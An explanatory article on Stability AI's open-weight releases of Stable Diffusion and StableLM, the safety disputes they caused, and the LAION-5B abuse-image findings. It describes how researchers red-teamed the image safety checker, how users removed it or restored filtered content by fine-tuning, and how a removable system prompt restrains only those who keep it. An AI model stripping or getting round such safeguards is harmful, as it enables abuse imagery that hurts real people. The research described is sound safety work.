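# Stability AI's Open Release of Models under Emad Mostaque and the Safety Disputes It Caused

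## The 2022 release of Stable Diffusion and the first dispute over misuse

Emad Mostaque, a former hedge fund manager, founded the London company Stability AI in 2020 to develop generative artificial intelligence, software that produces images, text or sound on request. The company became widely known in August 2022 for Stable Diffusion, a model that turns a written description into a picture. OpenAI, a laboratory in San Francisco, already offered such a model, DALL-E 2, and Google had built another, Imagen. Neither company let the public download its model, partly for fear of misuse. Stability AI let anyone download Stable Diffusion, run it on their own computer and alter it. Mostaque, who led the company until March 2024, argued that this was more democratic than leaving the technology with a few firms, and later that it was also safer. Critics answered that nobody would be able to stop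 people from using the model to make abusive images.

### Who built the model

Most of the science behind Stable Diffusion came from outside Stability AI. The company's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* credits two researchers with leading the work: Patrick Esser of Runway, which develops AI tools for video editing, and Robin Rombach of the Machine Vision & Learning group at LMU Munich, formerly CompVis at Heidelberg University. Both had already helped invent latent diffusion, the technique the model uses. LMU Munich's *Revolutionizing image generation by AI* (2022) attributes the underlying algorithm to the Munich group, under the computer scientist Björn Ommer. The non-profit LAION supplied the training data from LAION-5B, its public list of more than five billion links to captioned web images.

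Stability AI contributed a computing cluster of 4,000 Nvidia A100 chips and help from its research team, and it had earlier supported the making of LAION-5B. In a November 2022 post, which Ommer Lab's *Stable Diffusion in the Press* reproduces, Mostaque wrote that Stable Diffusion "came from" the Munich group. But he was the public face of the release, and the criticism went to him and his company.

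### Weights, downloads and hosted services

A text-to-image model makes a picture from a typed description, called a prompt. It starts with random noise and removes it in steps until a picture matching the prompt remains. What the model learns from captioned images is stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and anyone who has the weights can run the model. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) reported that training Stable Diffusion took more than 250 high-end graphics processors (GPUs) about a month and cost roughly $600,000. The finished weights filled 4.2 gigabytes, and optimised versions ran on home computers several years old.

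An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Users can also fine-tune it, which means training it further on new data to change what it does. For example, the columnist Parmy Olson wrote in a Bloomberg piece, which the Taipei Times carried, that somebody with many photographs of Donald Trump could retrain Stable Diffusion to make much more convincing fakes of him.

DALL-E 2 ran on OpenAI's computers, so the company could refuse a prompt or withhold the resulting image. It used this control to block pictures of specific individuals and of politically sensitive subjects such as Ukraine. Stability AI also ran a hosted service, a website called DreamStudio, where it restricted sexual and violent prompts. The day before the release, The Decoder's *Open Source DALL-E "Stable Diffusion" is now available via website* (2022) pointed out that the downloadable version would have no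 such restrictions. Stability AI could therefore enforce its rules about what people should make with Stable Diffusion only on its own computers.

### The release and its two safeguards

Stability AI released Stable Diffusion in two stages. On 10 August 2022 it announced that researchers could apply for the weights, and said that more than 10,000 testers were already making 1.7 million images a day with the model. On 22 August it opened the download to everyone. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* described efforts towards "a safe and ethical release" and listed two safeguards, a licence and a safety checker.

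The licence, CompVis' *CreativeML Open RAIL-M* (2022), is one of the OpenRAIL family. It lets people use, change and sell the model without paying a fee, but forbids a list of uses. Users may not break the law with it, exploit or harm minors, harass or defame people, or spread verifiably false information to hurt others. The list does not include pornography as such. Under the licence, users are accountable for the output they generate, and anyone who passes the model on must impose the same bans on the next user.

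That made the licence somewhat enforceable against businesses. A firm selling an app built on Stable Diffusion had to write the bans into its own terms, and a firm with a name and an address can be sued. The licence was much harder to enforce against private individuals. The Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin judged it ineffective because users who ignored it faced no penalty. This is slightly overstated, since the licence's drafters wrote that they added the bans so that the licensor could enforce them. But a licensor must first learn of a breach, and a person who makes pictures at home and keeps them there gives no sign of one. The licence also reserves a right to restrict misuse "remotely or otherwise", but this has no effect on a copy on a computer that never contacts the licensor. And because the copyright grant is irrevocable, the licensors could not simply withdraw the model from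 everyone if it turned out to be harmful.

The safety checker, which the company called the Safety Classifier, is a separate program that tests each picture after the model has made it and before the user sees it. Stability AI published no account of how it worked, so researchers in Zurich and at the Centre for the Governance of AI reconstructed it from the code. *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* (Rando, Paleka and colleagues, 2022) describes how the checker converts the picture into a numerical summary, compares that with the summaries of 17 unwanted concepts, and blacks the picture out if it is too close to any of them. All 17 concepts were sexual. Three further concepts, all depictions of children, made the test stricter whenever a picture resembled them. The checker did not cover violence, and violent pictures of children passed. It also wrongly blocked 8 of 15 harmless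 pictures of Trump in a swimsuit, but none when the researchers put Joe Biden in his place.

The developers had stored the 17 concepts only in coded form. They told the researchers that they wanted to spare users the explicit words, which is a fair reason, but as a result people building apps on the model could not tell that the checker would let violence through. The developers added the checker to the code only three days before the release, so outsiders had hardly any time to discover this.

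Even a better checker would have been optional, because it was part of the software around the weights. Stability AI announced that the checker's settings "can be readily adjusted". The company said the checker was meant to remove pictures that "may not be desired by the model user", and it was reasonable for that purpose, since a user who did not want to see nudity would mostly not see it. But it did not protect a person whose face a stranger put into a pornographic picture, because the stranger decided whether the checker ran.

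### Mostaque's case for open release

Around the time of the release, Mostaque told Olson that "a bunch of self-appointed people in Palo Alto" should not decide who could use such models, and that he was more concerned with public access to AI than with the harm his software might do. On Hard Fork (2022), a New York Times podcast, he called Stable Diffusion "one of the ultimate tools for freedom of expression". He found other AI developers' caution condescending. The Decoder quoted him as saying, "A percentage of people are simply unpleasant and weird, but that's humanity," and he predicted that the hundreds of thousands of people developing on the model would also build defences against its misuse.

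Mostaque expected 99 percent of users to mean well. By October, more than 200,000 people had downloaded the code, according to company figures in a New York Times report relayed by apicciano in *A Coming-Out Party for Stable Diffusion Image Generator and Generative A.I*. Even if Mostaque was right, the other 1 percent came to more than 2,000 people, each with a copy that nobody could monitor.

Mostaque also argued that a flood of fake images was coming anyway and that people would learn to distrust pictures. This is an argument about marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what existing tools already make possible. Olson partly accepted it. She wrote that somebody else would have released such a model if Stability AI had not, and that Photoshop could still produce a better fake of a politician. But Photoshop takes skill, while anyone with a keyboard could rerun Stable Diffusion until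 a picture looked right. No other open model came close to it in quality in August 2022, so the release did add risk at the time, regardless of what might have been released a year later.

In January 2023 Mostaque made his most concrete complaint, telling Smith (2023) in *OpenAI's actions 'fundamentally wrong', says Stability AI's Emad Mostaque* that OpenAI had banned all Ukrainians. He said that if OpenAI were the only provider of image models, a whole country under attack would lose these creative tools. Smith reported that people in Ukraine, China, Russia, Afghanistan, Belarus, Venezuela and Iran could not use ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. An OpenAI spokesperson did not explain what prevented access in Ukraine, but said that conditions in certain countries made it "difficult or impossible" to provide access in a way consistent with the company's mission, and that it was working to add more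 locations.

The complaint is a good argument against having a single supplier, but a weaker one for unrestricted downloads, since a rival hosted service that accepted Ukrainian customers would also have resolved it. People who download the model can keep it even if Stability AI later changes its policy, whether by choice or under government pressure, and so can people who misuse it.

Stability AI told users in its release post that ethical and legal use was "your responsibility", and the licence makes them accountable for their output. Mostaque had been blunter on the company's Discord server, a chat forum for its users, where he wrote that those who wanted to make sexual or offensive things should "make it on your own GPUs when the model is released".

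### Misuse in the first weeks

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 314* dates the first reported abuse to 17 August, before the public release, when users of 4chan, an anonymous message board, made pornographic fakes of celebrities with a copy of the model leaked there. The French outlet ActuIA also reported the leak. If the date is right, the copy was circulating two days before the checker was added to the public code. The leak also shows how little the first stage of the release could achieve as a trial among researchers, since a single recipient could end it by sharing the model.

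CSET observed that after 22 August people quickly built and shared versions without the checker, and that pornographic images, some of real people, appeared on 4chan and Reddit. These reports showed how soon the abuse began but not how widespread it was, because nobody could count the images people made on their own computers and did not post.

### Representative Eshoo's letter

On 22 September 2022 Anna Eshoo, a California Democrat in the US House of Representatives, wrote to the National Security Advisor and the head of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. She called the release of Stable Diffusion "unsafe" and asked them to act against it and similar releases. Vote Smart has published the letter in full.

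She had evidence for several of her charges. She wrote that people had posted Stable Diffusion pictures of badly beaten Asian women in chat rooms, and that 4chan had whole threads of pornography made with the model, some of it showing real people. She added that users could easily get around the checker, and that the download permitted pictures DALL-E 2 blocked. Stability AI's own release post supports her claim about the checker, and reports from the first weeks support her claim about pornography. Findings that Rando and colleagues published in October, after she wrote, strengthen her case on violence. They imply that the checker would have let the pictures of beaten women through even with its settings unchanged.

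Other charges went further than the evidence. Eshoo wrote that Stability AI had taken "no discernable steps" against misuse before the release, but she mentioned both the licence and the checker in the same letter. She could fairly have called them weak. She also quoted Mostaque's Discord message and accused him of directing users towards illicit content that he knew, or should have known, would probably include illegal material. His message was careless, but it was about sexual and offensive pictures, most of which are lawful in the United States, and it can equally be read as a rule for the company's own servers.

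Her suggestion that money motivated the release rested on press reports that the company was seeking investment and had released the model soon after training it. Both reports were accurate. Stability AI said in its August announcement that it had trained the model "over the last month", and in October it raised $101 million at a valuation of $1 billion, according to Fortune (2024). But neither fact establishes a motive, and Mostaque had openly stated one that predated the investors.

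In the letter's most serious passage, Eshoo inferred that it was "both plausible and probable" that people had used the model to make pornographic images of real minors, and that this had created a market for such images. She cited no case and acknowledged that the extent of illegal use was unknowable. The first part of her inference was still sound. The model could make both sexual images and images of children, outsiders could not see what people made with it at home, and whoever wrote the checker had taken the danger seriously enough to add a special rule for depictions of children. Meyer (2022) reported in *Stable Diffusion's push to develop A.I. 'art' technology is like a sprint* that Mostaque himself was naming the risk by the end of November. Direct evidence that people had made such images emerged only later, and Eshoo had no evidence at the time that a market for them existed.

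### The reply: a moral panic

On 10 October 2022, the Foundation for American Innovation, a US technology-policy think tank, published an answer titled *The Moral Panic Over Open-Source Generative AI*. Its author, Ryan Khurana, was chief of staff at WOMBO.ai, which sells generative AI, so he had an interest in the outcome, which the article disclosed. He argued that every general-purpose tool has bad uses, and that American policy had succeeded by punishing people who commit crimes with a tool instead of restricting the tool beforehand. He added that nobody holds Photoshop responsible for what its users draw, and that the First Amendment protects a great deal of offensive or pornographic speech.

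He had good evidence that the release was useful. Within two months, developers had built many products on Stability AI's paid interface, which did filter content, and others had recreated features of DALL-E 2 at much lower cost. He was also right that much of what Eshoo objected to was legal. But he did not address her point about minors, where the First Amendment did not help his case. He also conceded the fact her case depended on, that people with the code could remove any filtering and run the model on their own hardware. Misuse can be punished only if somebody discovers it. A company that hosts a model has a record of each request, but when someone runs a downloaded copy, there may be no trace until a victim comes across the picture. Khurana replied that the same technology could help to detect illegal images, but in October 2022 this was only a hope, and detection would find only images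 that people shared.

"Moral panic" therefore fits Eshoo's account of Mostaque's motives better than her account of the model. Khurana had the stronger position on the remedy. Eshoo compared AI models to nuclear materials, which yield both energy and weapons, and asked the White House to investigate the use of export controls, which limit the transfer of sensitive goods and technical data abroad. It was already too late to do this for Stable Diffusion. Mostaque had told Olson in August that developers in Russia had replicated the model, and every copy came with an irrevocable licence. Eshoo also did not explain how American export rules would bind a London company releasing the work of a Munich research group. Controls could only have mattered for models not yet released, and she proposed no test for deciding which of those were unsafe.

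Later in October she sent a second letter, on biosecurity. According to DataGuidance, she cited Stable Diffusion as her example of a model released without proper safeguards, and warned that models for designing medicines could be used to design lethal molecules. The Commerce Department eventually imposed export controls on another company's models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, in June 2026. Four members of Congress then wrote to the department to ask what legal authority it had relied on and what criteria it had used to judge the models, according to *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo.

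## StableLM and the argument that open models are safer

In 2022 Mostaque defended open release mainly as a matter of access and free expression. Stability AI extended the policy to language models, which write text and computer code, when it released StableLM in April 2023. In May it told the US Senate that open models were safer than closed ones.

### StableLM

Stability AI launched StableLM on 19 April 2023 in two sizes, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. Parameters are mostly the model's weights, and their number is a rough measure of its size. GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, had 175 billion. Each size came as a base model for other developers to build on and as a chat version fine-tuned to follow instructions.

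The base models carried a Creative Commons licence that allowed commercial use as long as people credited Stability AI and marked their changes. It listed no forbidden uses, so StableLM had less legal protection against misuse than Stable Diffusion, whose OpenRAIL licence banned harassment and the exploitation of minors. Ben Brooks, the company's head of public policy, told a Senate subcommittee in July 2023 that it released its "flagship" models under ethical use licences, according to his written testimony, *Artificial Intelligence and Intellectual Property*. That was true of Stable Diffusion but not of StableLM. When the company replaced the 7-billion-parameter base model that August, it asked people not to use the new one in ways that "may cause harm or distress". But it put this request in the model card, *StableLM-Base-Alpha-7B-v2*, a description published alongside the weights, and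 kept the same licence.

The chat version was for non-commercial use only because the company had fine-tuned it on data from Alpaca, a Stanford project with the same restriction, and not as a safety measure. Another model card, Stability AI's *stablelm-tuned-alpha-7b*, describes the safeguards. One of the five fine-tuning datasets recorded preferences about how helpful and harmless an assistant's answers were. The developers also wrote a system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before every conversation, which stated that StableLM "will refuse to participate in anything that could harm a human". Users who download the model can remove this prompt, so it restrains only those who leave it in place. The company acknowledged that fine-tuning could not remove all bias and toxicity.

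Early users found StableLM weak, and Mostaque called it "very alpha". Gizmodo's *The Makers of Stable Diffusion Now Have Their Own AI Language Model* reported complaints that it could not give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. Bloomberg Law's *Stability AI Launches ChatGPT Rival, With Some Kinks to Work Out* (2023) reported that it could also falter on sensitive questions.

Stability AI presented the small size as a principle. Its launch announcement said the company was pursuing efficient and practical performance, "not a quest for god-like intelligence", which Gizmodo took as a dig at OpenAI. Small models can run on people's own devices, so developers need not depend on one or two suppliers. In September 2023, Brooks told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, had cost about $100 million to develop, while people could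 train small models on desktop hardware and run them on a smartphone, according to the committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023).

The company also argued that modest, practical models reduced the risk of misuse and of "runaway" AI. The argument is convincing about runaway AI, because a model that struggles with a sandwich recipe is too weak to escape human control. It is only half right about misuse. A weak model gives a criminal less help, but if it runs on his phone, no company can see what he asks it. The models' small size was also not entirely a choice. Stability AI's download page, *StableLM* (2023), listed versions with 15, 30 and 65 billion parameters as in progress and one with 175 billion, the size of GPT-3, as planned.

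Few developers adopted StableLM. *Comments on Dual Use Foundation AI Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), Stability AI's submission to the US government, reports the company's own analysis of models on Hugging Face, the main site where developers share them. By February 2024, 128 outside developers had released 258 variants of StableLM, while 4,560 had released 12,132 variants of Meta's Llama. People had downloaded the StableLM variants about 18,550 times and the Llama variants 11.6 million times. Inconsistent naming makes these totals approximate, but it cannot explain why Llama had 47 times as many variants as StableLM.

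Stability AI had more success with Llama 2 than with StableLM. Brooks told the Lords that his team had fine-tuned Llama 2 within days of its release, that the result was for a time the best open language model in the world, and that people had downloaded it about 300,000 times in a month. This is a good example of how open weights help smaller companies compete. So few people built on StableLM that it is poor evidence for or against the safety of open models.

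### The Senate letter of May 2023

On 13 May 2023 Mostaque wrote to Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, who led the Senate Judiciary subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. With the letter, Stability AI (2023) sent a longer paper making the case for open models. The company argued that AI models would become the backbone of the digital economy, so the public had an interest in how well they worked. It said that researchers and authorities can test a model, find its risks and develop safeguards if the weights are public, but may otherwise have to trust the developer. It also argued that open models spread power, because small firms can build on them cheaply, and a bank or public agency can adapt one without handing its data to a supplier. Mostaque concluded that policymakers should "vigorously promote openness in AI".

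Stability AI's own history supports the point about inspection. Researchers were able to discover in 2022 that Stable Diffusion's safety checker did not screen for violence because the code was public. Nobody outside OpenAI could have examined DALL-E 2's filters in the same way.

Publishing a model's weights does not by itself make the model transparent. Stability AI launched StableLM without describing the new dataset it had trained the model on, and promised details "in due course". Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues pointed out in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that studying how a model picks up bias requires its training data as well as its weights, and most developers of open models do not release that data.

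Outsiders can repair open models, but these repairs only help when users install them. If a researcher discovers that a model gives dangerous medical advice and publishes a corrected version, a hospital will install it because it wants a model that works. Someone who uses a model to make abusive images can keep using the uncorrected version they already have. Openness can therefore make a model safer for users who want it to be safe, but it does little to prevent deliberate misuse. Stability AI drew much the same distinction in 2024, when it separated "product safety risks" from "misuse risks" and acknowledged that open models posed "unique challenges" for preventing misuse.

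Kapoor and colleagues agreed that open models let more people decide how AI should behave and can increase competition among the firms that build on them. But they doubted that open models would reduce the dominance of the few companies that supply chips and computing power, and noted that nobody had properly measured the economic benefits.

The company also conceded in the paper that "extremely powerful models may require additional safeguards to prevent serious misuse". It suggested that authorities consider security guidelines for organisations developing such models, and that cloud computing firms report very large training runs. Security guidelines meant to prevent theft make little sense for a model that anyone can download. The concession therefore implies that some models should stay closed, though Mostaque did not say so and proposed no threshold. Brooks came closer to saying this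 in the Lords, where he said that developers of open and closed models alike should check for unsafe capabilities and then "decide whether we expose or release that model publicly".

Mostaque had already shown that he took such risks seriously. On 22 March 2023 he signed an open letter from the non-profit Future of Life Institute that called for a pause in training the most powerful models. He told the senators that he was one of the few chief executives in the industry to have signed it, and described it more mildly as a call for "greater caution". Stability AI released StableLM four weeks after he signed. The release did not contradict the letter, because a model with 7 billion parameters was far from the most powerful. But signing required little sacrifice from him, since a pause would have mainly affected larger competitors.

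### Four layers of defence

Stability AI gave its fullest answer to the question of misuse in March 2024, in a comment to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Department of Commerce. A presidential executive order had instructed the department to report on the benefits and risks of open-weight models, and the NTIA had asked for comments. Stability AI's comment names Brooks as the contact and Mostaque did not sign it, so it is best read as the company's position.

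In *Comments on Dual Use Foundation AI Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, Stability AI conceded that no "silver bullets" could eliminate misuse, but described four safeguards that make it harder. The developer can make the model safer, for example by filtering its training data. The deployer, who runs the model for others, can block prompts and images and add invisible watermarks. Users are subject to laws against fraud, defamation and other abuses. Platforms such as social networks can detect harmful content and limit its spread.

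Suppose a man breaks the OpenRAIL licence by asking for a sexual picture of a female colleague to humiliate her. The table shows what happens to his request on Stability AI's hosted service and on a copy of the model on his own computer.

| Layer | Hosted service | Downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Filtered training data makes the picture harder to produce | The same, until somebody fine-tunes the model on sexual images |
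| Deployer | Filters check the prompt and the picture; a picture that passes carries a watermark | The man is the deployer and decides whether any filter or watermark operates |
| User | The law applies, and the company has a record of the request | The law applies, but there may be no record |
| Platform | Can use the watermark to identify the picture if he posts it | May have no watermark to use, and sees nothing if he shares the picture privately |

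An offender who downloads the model can switch off every defence except the law and the platforms, and neither can act until the image exists and somebody finds it. The company wrote that the four layers "cumulatively" provide an effective defence. Several imperfect barriers add up to a good one if they fail independently, because an offender who gets past one still has to get past the next. But these layers can fail together, because downloading the model removes the deployer's filters, exposes the model to fine-tuning and may leave the platforms without the watermark.

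Stability AI told NTIA that federal law imposed no criminal liability on people who intentionally distributed intimate images without consent, and it urged Congress to act. The proposal was constructive, but the lack of criminal liability meant that the law, one of the four defences, was also incomplete against the kind of misuse that critics had been reporting since August 2022.

### What researchers found about sexual imagery

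Six weeks after the Senate letter, the Stanford Internet Observatory and Thorn, a US non-profit that works against child sexual exploitation, published *Generative ML and CSAM* (Thiel, Stroebel and Portnoff, 2023). The report found that advances by developers of open image models had produced increasingly realistic adult pornography, and that people had used the same models and techniques to make child sexual abuse material. In a sample of online communities devoted to child sexual abuse, Thorn found that photorealistic computer-generated images made up less than 1 percent of the files shared, but that the proportion had risen consistently since August 2022.

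This confirmed what Representative Eshoo had inferred in 2022, when she had no case to cite. The figure shows that generated images were still a small part of the problem in mid-2023, but it covers only what people shared in the communities sampled. The rise began in August 2022, when Stable Diffusion was released, but the timing does not prove that this one model caused it.

Later evidence strengthens the connection. According to the review *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025), the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds abuse images online and works to have them removed, identified more than 20,000 suspected AI-generated items in 2023. That figure is not a count of images that analysts had confirmed as illegal. The review called the arrival of open diffusion models in 2021 and 2022 a "significant step-change" because people without technical skill could now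 make such material. A Thorn case study published by Partnership on AI (2024), a non-profit that develops guidance for the industry, reported that models built on Stable Diffusion 1.5 remained the most popular means of making this material in dark-web abuse communities. Offenders had in some cases fine-tuned the models on real abuse images.

Stability AI had a partial answer to this last finding. Its NTIA comment noted that Runway, its former research partner, had released version 1.5, and that Stability AI had taken over exclusive development only from version 2.0. It also said that the company filtered unsafe images out of the training data for the versions it developed alone. But Stability AI had itself promoted and launched the original Stable Diffusion on the same open terms. The Thorn finding also dates from November 2024, two years after the company took over development. No developer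 could recall the older model, and offenders had no reason to switch to a safer successor while the older one still worked.

The two remaining defences, the law and the platforms, also work less well against generated images than against photographs. In *Addressing Computer-Generated Child Sex Abuse Imagery*, Pfefferkorn (2024) explained that American law can punish people for a generated image if it shows an identifiable real child or if the model's training data included real abuse images. Otherwise the First Amendment probably protects the image unless it is obscene, which is harder for prosecutors to prove. She expected platforms to report both real and generated images and leave the authorities to tell them apart, although the authorities already had more reports than they could easily handle. Hash matching cannot solve this, because it recognises only images that investigators have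 seen before, and every generated image is new.

### Marginal risk, from fake nudes to bioweapons

None of this evidence settles how much of the harm would have happened without open models. In its NTIA comment Stability AI returned to the comparison with Photoshop and extended it to Word and WhatsApp. Kapoor and colleagues made such comparisons systematic. They proposed six steps for judging marginal risk. An analyst should:

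1. identify the threat and who might carry it out;
2. establish how much of the harm exists without open models;
3. establish what defences already exist;
4. look for evidence that open models add to the harm;
5. ask how easily new defences could deal with the addition;
6. state the remaining uncertainties and assumptions.

They then examined seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse, such as disinformation, bioweapons or CSAM, and found that six had not completed all the steps. They added that an incomplete study is not necessarily wrong, but it does not show, on its own, that open models have increased the risk.

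When Kapoor and colleagues worked through the steps themselves for sexual images made without consent, they found a "considerable" marginal risk. Before open models of this kind existed, people had already used a single Telegram bot to make more than 100,000 sexualised images of women. But open models could be tailored to a particular person and then used by people with no special skill, who could easily get around any built-in safeguards. Since the models ran on an iPhone or a MacBook, they judged that stopping the models' spread was generally not feasible, though websites could still remove versions made specifically for abuse. The finding is more credible because the paper is generally sympathetic to openness and several of its 25 authors worked for organisations that release or host open models, including Meta, EleutherAI and Hugging Face.

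Stability AI told NTIA that there was "limited evidence" that open models made chemical, biological or nuclear attacks materially easier than search engines already did, and that restrictions should require more than speculation. Kapoor and colleagues cited two studies from January 2024, by the RAND Corporation and OpenAI, which found that language models did not significantly improve access to the information needed for a biological attack compared with the internet alone. Kapoor and colleagues added that getting this information might not be the main obstacle to an attack.

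The company described that evidence fairly. But the studies tested the language models of the time, and their results do not apply to the far more capable models that followed. Kapoor and colleagues expected marginal risk to change as models improved. The company also told NTIA to assume that open equivalents would quickly follow closed models, citing gaps of about four months for image models and eight to ten months for language models. If so, a dangerous capability that first appeared in a closed model could be available for anyone to download within a year.

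Demanding proof of harm before restricting a release is also more reasonable for some harms than for others. Proof of harm from fake sexual images came within weeks, and the damage, though serious, fell on one victim at a time. The first clear proof that a model could help someone build a biological weapon might be an attack, and by then nobody could withdraw the weights. The company seemed to accept this near the end of its comment, where it wrote that for such weapons "a single instance of theft or misuse could pose an unacceptable risk", and that regulators might therefore focus on any weights without heightened security controls, including those of closed models. Weights that anyone can download have no such controls, so a rule like this would cover every open model capable of helping with such an attack.

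## Filtered training data and the abuse images found in LAION-5B

Filtering the training data was the first of the four safeguards that Stability AI described to the NTIA. For an open-weight model, this has an advantage over a safety checker because users cannot switch it off in the settings. Stability AI introduced such a filter with Stable Diffusion 2.0 in November 2022. Version 1.5, which another company had published a month earlier, had no such filter, and offenders came to prefer it. In December 2023, a researcher at Stanford found that LAION-5B, the source of the training data for all these versions, contained links to child sexual abuse material (CSAM).

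### Who published version 1.5

Runway, whose researcher Patrick Esser had co-led the original work, uploaded version 1.5 to Hugging Face in October 2022. Stability AI asked Hugging Face to take it down. In the public thread *Report : Legal issue(s)*, Hugging Face employee julien-c wrote that Stability AI had described the model as a leak of its intellectual property. Runway's chief executive replied that there had been no breach. He called the model a continuation of work by Runway and LMU Munich, and thanked Stability AI for donating the computing power to retrain it. Stability AI's lawyers then withdrew the request.

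Commenters in the thread believed that Stability AI had delayed version 1.5 for safety reasons after Representative Eshoo's letter. This is plausible, since the company filtered its next version, but Hugging Face mentioned only intellectual property when it reported the request. One commenter predicted that restricting later versions would lead fewer people to upgrade.

Stability AI later told the NTIA, correctly, that Runway had released version 1.5. But in October 2022 Stability AI had claimed the model as its own property, and Thorn's *Mitigating the risk of generative AI models creating Child Sexual Abuse Materials* lists the company as the supplier of computing power for the model and, with Hugging Face, as a funder of LAION-5B.

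### The filter in versions 2.0 and 2.1

The filter for version 2.0 was a classifier built by LAION. It estimated how likely each image was to be sexually explicit, or "NSFW" (not safe for work), on a scale from 0 to 1. The developers dropped every image that scored above 0.1, a threshold that Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2 Model Card* calls "conservative".

A threshold this low also throws away many harmless pictures. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) acknowledged that the filter had "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset", so that users had to work harder to get good pictures of people. Two weeks after version 2.0, the company therefore released version 2.1 with a looser filter. It did not start again from nothing. According to Microsoft's *stabilityai-stable-diffusion-2-1*, a copy of the model card, the developers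 trained version 2.0 for another 55,000 steps at the old threshold and then for 155,000 steps at 0.98. (The paragraph on training data in the same card still gives only the stricter figure.)

At 0.98 the filter drops only pictures that the classifier is almost certain are explicit. Suppose it gives a photograph of a woman in a swimsuit a score of 0.5:

| Version | Published by | Threshold | The swimsuit photograph |
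|---|---|---|---|
| Original, August 2022 | Stability AI and research partners | None | Allowed |
| 1.5, October 2022 | Runway | None | Allowed |
| 2.0, November 2022 | Stability AI | 0.1 | Dropped |
| 2.1, December 2022 | Stability AI | 0.1, then 0.98 | Dropped at first, then allowed |

Stability AI said that the looser filter still removed adult content and produced fewer false positives. Raising the threshold does reduce false positives, but it also lets through more of the explicit images that the classifier was unsure about. The company gave no figures for either kind of error.

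Mostaque said the filter was meant to protect children. "You can't have children and NSFW content in an open model," he wrote on Discord, according to The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests*. His reasoning was sound, because a model trained on both can combine them. But the original model, released three months earlier, was trained on both, so by his rule Stability AI should not have released it.

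Some users called the filter censorship. A moderator of Unstable Diffusion, a community project for sexual images, argued that nobody stops an artist's brush from painting anything, and the project planned to raise money for unrestricted models. Commenters in the thread about version 1.5 had already objected that a model cannot draw clothed bodies well if its training data contains no unclothed ones. Version 2.0 did have trouble drawing people, although Stability AI said this was because the training data had fewer pictures of people of any kind.

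Mostaque answered that no critic had explained why anyone should publish a model trained on both kinds of picture. He said users who wanted sexual content could restore it by fine-tuning, since adding something to a model is much easier than removing it. He compared Stable Diffusion to a pizza base that users could top as they liked. This was meant to reassure artists, but because users could restore what the filter had removed, it could not stop a determined abuser.

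Version 2.0 also had a new text encoder, the part of the model that interprets prompts. Mostaque said its training data contained fewer celebrities and artists, so many prompts that named them no longer worked as before. Users who wanted to keep using their old prompts, get better pictures of people or generate nudity therefore had good reasons to stay with version 1.5. David Thiel, chief technologist of the Stanford Internet Observatory, told Hendrix (2023), in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, that there were probably thousands of models based on version 1.5 by the end of 2023.

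### How Thiel searched LAION-5B

Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, investigated LAION-5B to measure how much abuse images might have contributed to training Stable Diffusion. He began in September 2023, after an outsider reported suspicious content in the dataset and could not get anyone to act. The outsider's sample produced no matches, but it led Thiel to look for a better method.

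Each entry in LAION-5B consists of a link, a caption and some further data, such as the picture's size and its explicitness score, and anyone who trains a model on the dataset must download the pictures from the links. Thiel could not check them all. The matching service he used accepted about five requests a second by default, a rate at which 5.85 billion links would have taken 37 years. He therefore started with the entries most likely to be illegal, judging by their captions and LAION's own explicitness scores. The search combined several methods:

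1. PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service for hash matching, fetched each picture and compared its digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images. These fingerprints are perceptual, which means that a picture still matches after small changes such as resizing.
2. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which may legally view such material, examined the matches and weeded out errors.
3. Thiel used the confirmed matches to find entries with similar content, by comparing numerical summaries of the pictures. This produced hundreds of thousands of new candidates for PhotoDNA.
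4. A classifier made by Thorn scored pictures that PhotoDNA did not recognise, and the Canadian centre examined those with the highest scores.
5. The US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children supplied exact fingerprints of known images, which Thiel compared with fingerprints already stored in the dataset. A match of this kind fails if anything in the file has changed.

The classifier could find new abuse images, which hash matching misses. But it makes more mistakes than hash matching, so people had to confirm its results. The researchers never viewed the abuse images themselves, according to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*.

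Thiel told Hendrix that LAION could have removed every known abuse image while building the dataset if it had worked with a child-safety organisation. LAION had instead used its own image classifier with a list of unwanted terms. One of them was "underaged", a legal concept that an image model does not really learn. 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* reported that LAION's leaders had discussed on Discord, as early as 2021, the possibility that such images were in their data.

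### What the figures count

Press reports gave different totals because they counted different things. According to 404 Media, Thiel found 3,226 suspected instances, of which outside organisations had validated 1,008. The "many hundreds" in the report's abstract includes only images already known to investigators. The report also estimated that anyone who had downloaded all the pictures in the dataset in late 2023 would possess "thousands of illegal images".

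The suspected instances make up about one link in 1.8 million. This is a minimum, since Thiel searched only the most suspicious part of the dataset and about 30 percent of the links he checked were already dead. He told Hendrix that the true number was probably at least 30 percent higher, and his "gut feeling" was two to five times what he had found. Some of the uncertainty comes from intimate pictures, many probably published without consent, in which nobody can tell whether the person is an adult.

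### What the images did to the models

The Stanford Internet Observatory announced that image models "are trained directly on CSAM". This is very probably true of version 1.5, but the evidence is indirect, because Thiel examined the links in late 2023, not the files the developers had downloaded in 2022. The dead links make the conclusion more likely, since pictures that had disappeared by 2023 may still have been online when the developers collected their data. Thiel also told Hendrix that the early models had trained on a broad section of LAION-5B, including the material with high explicitness scores.

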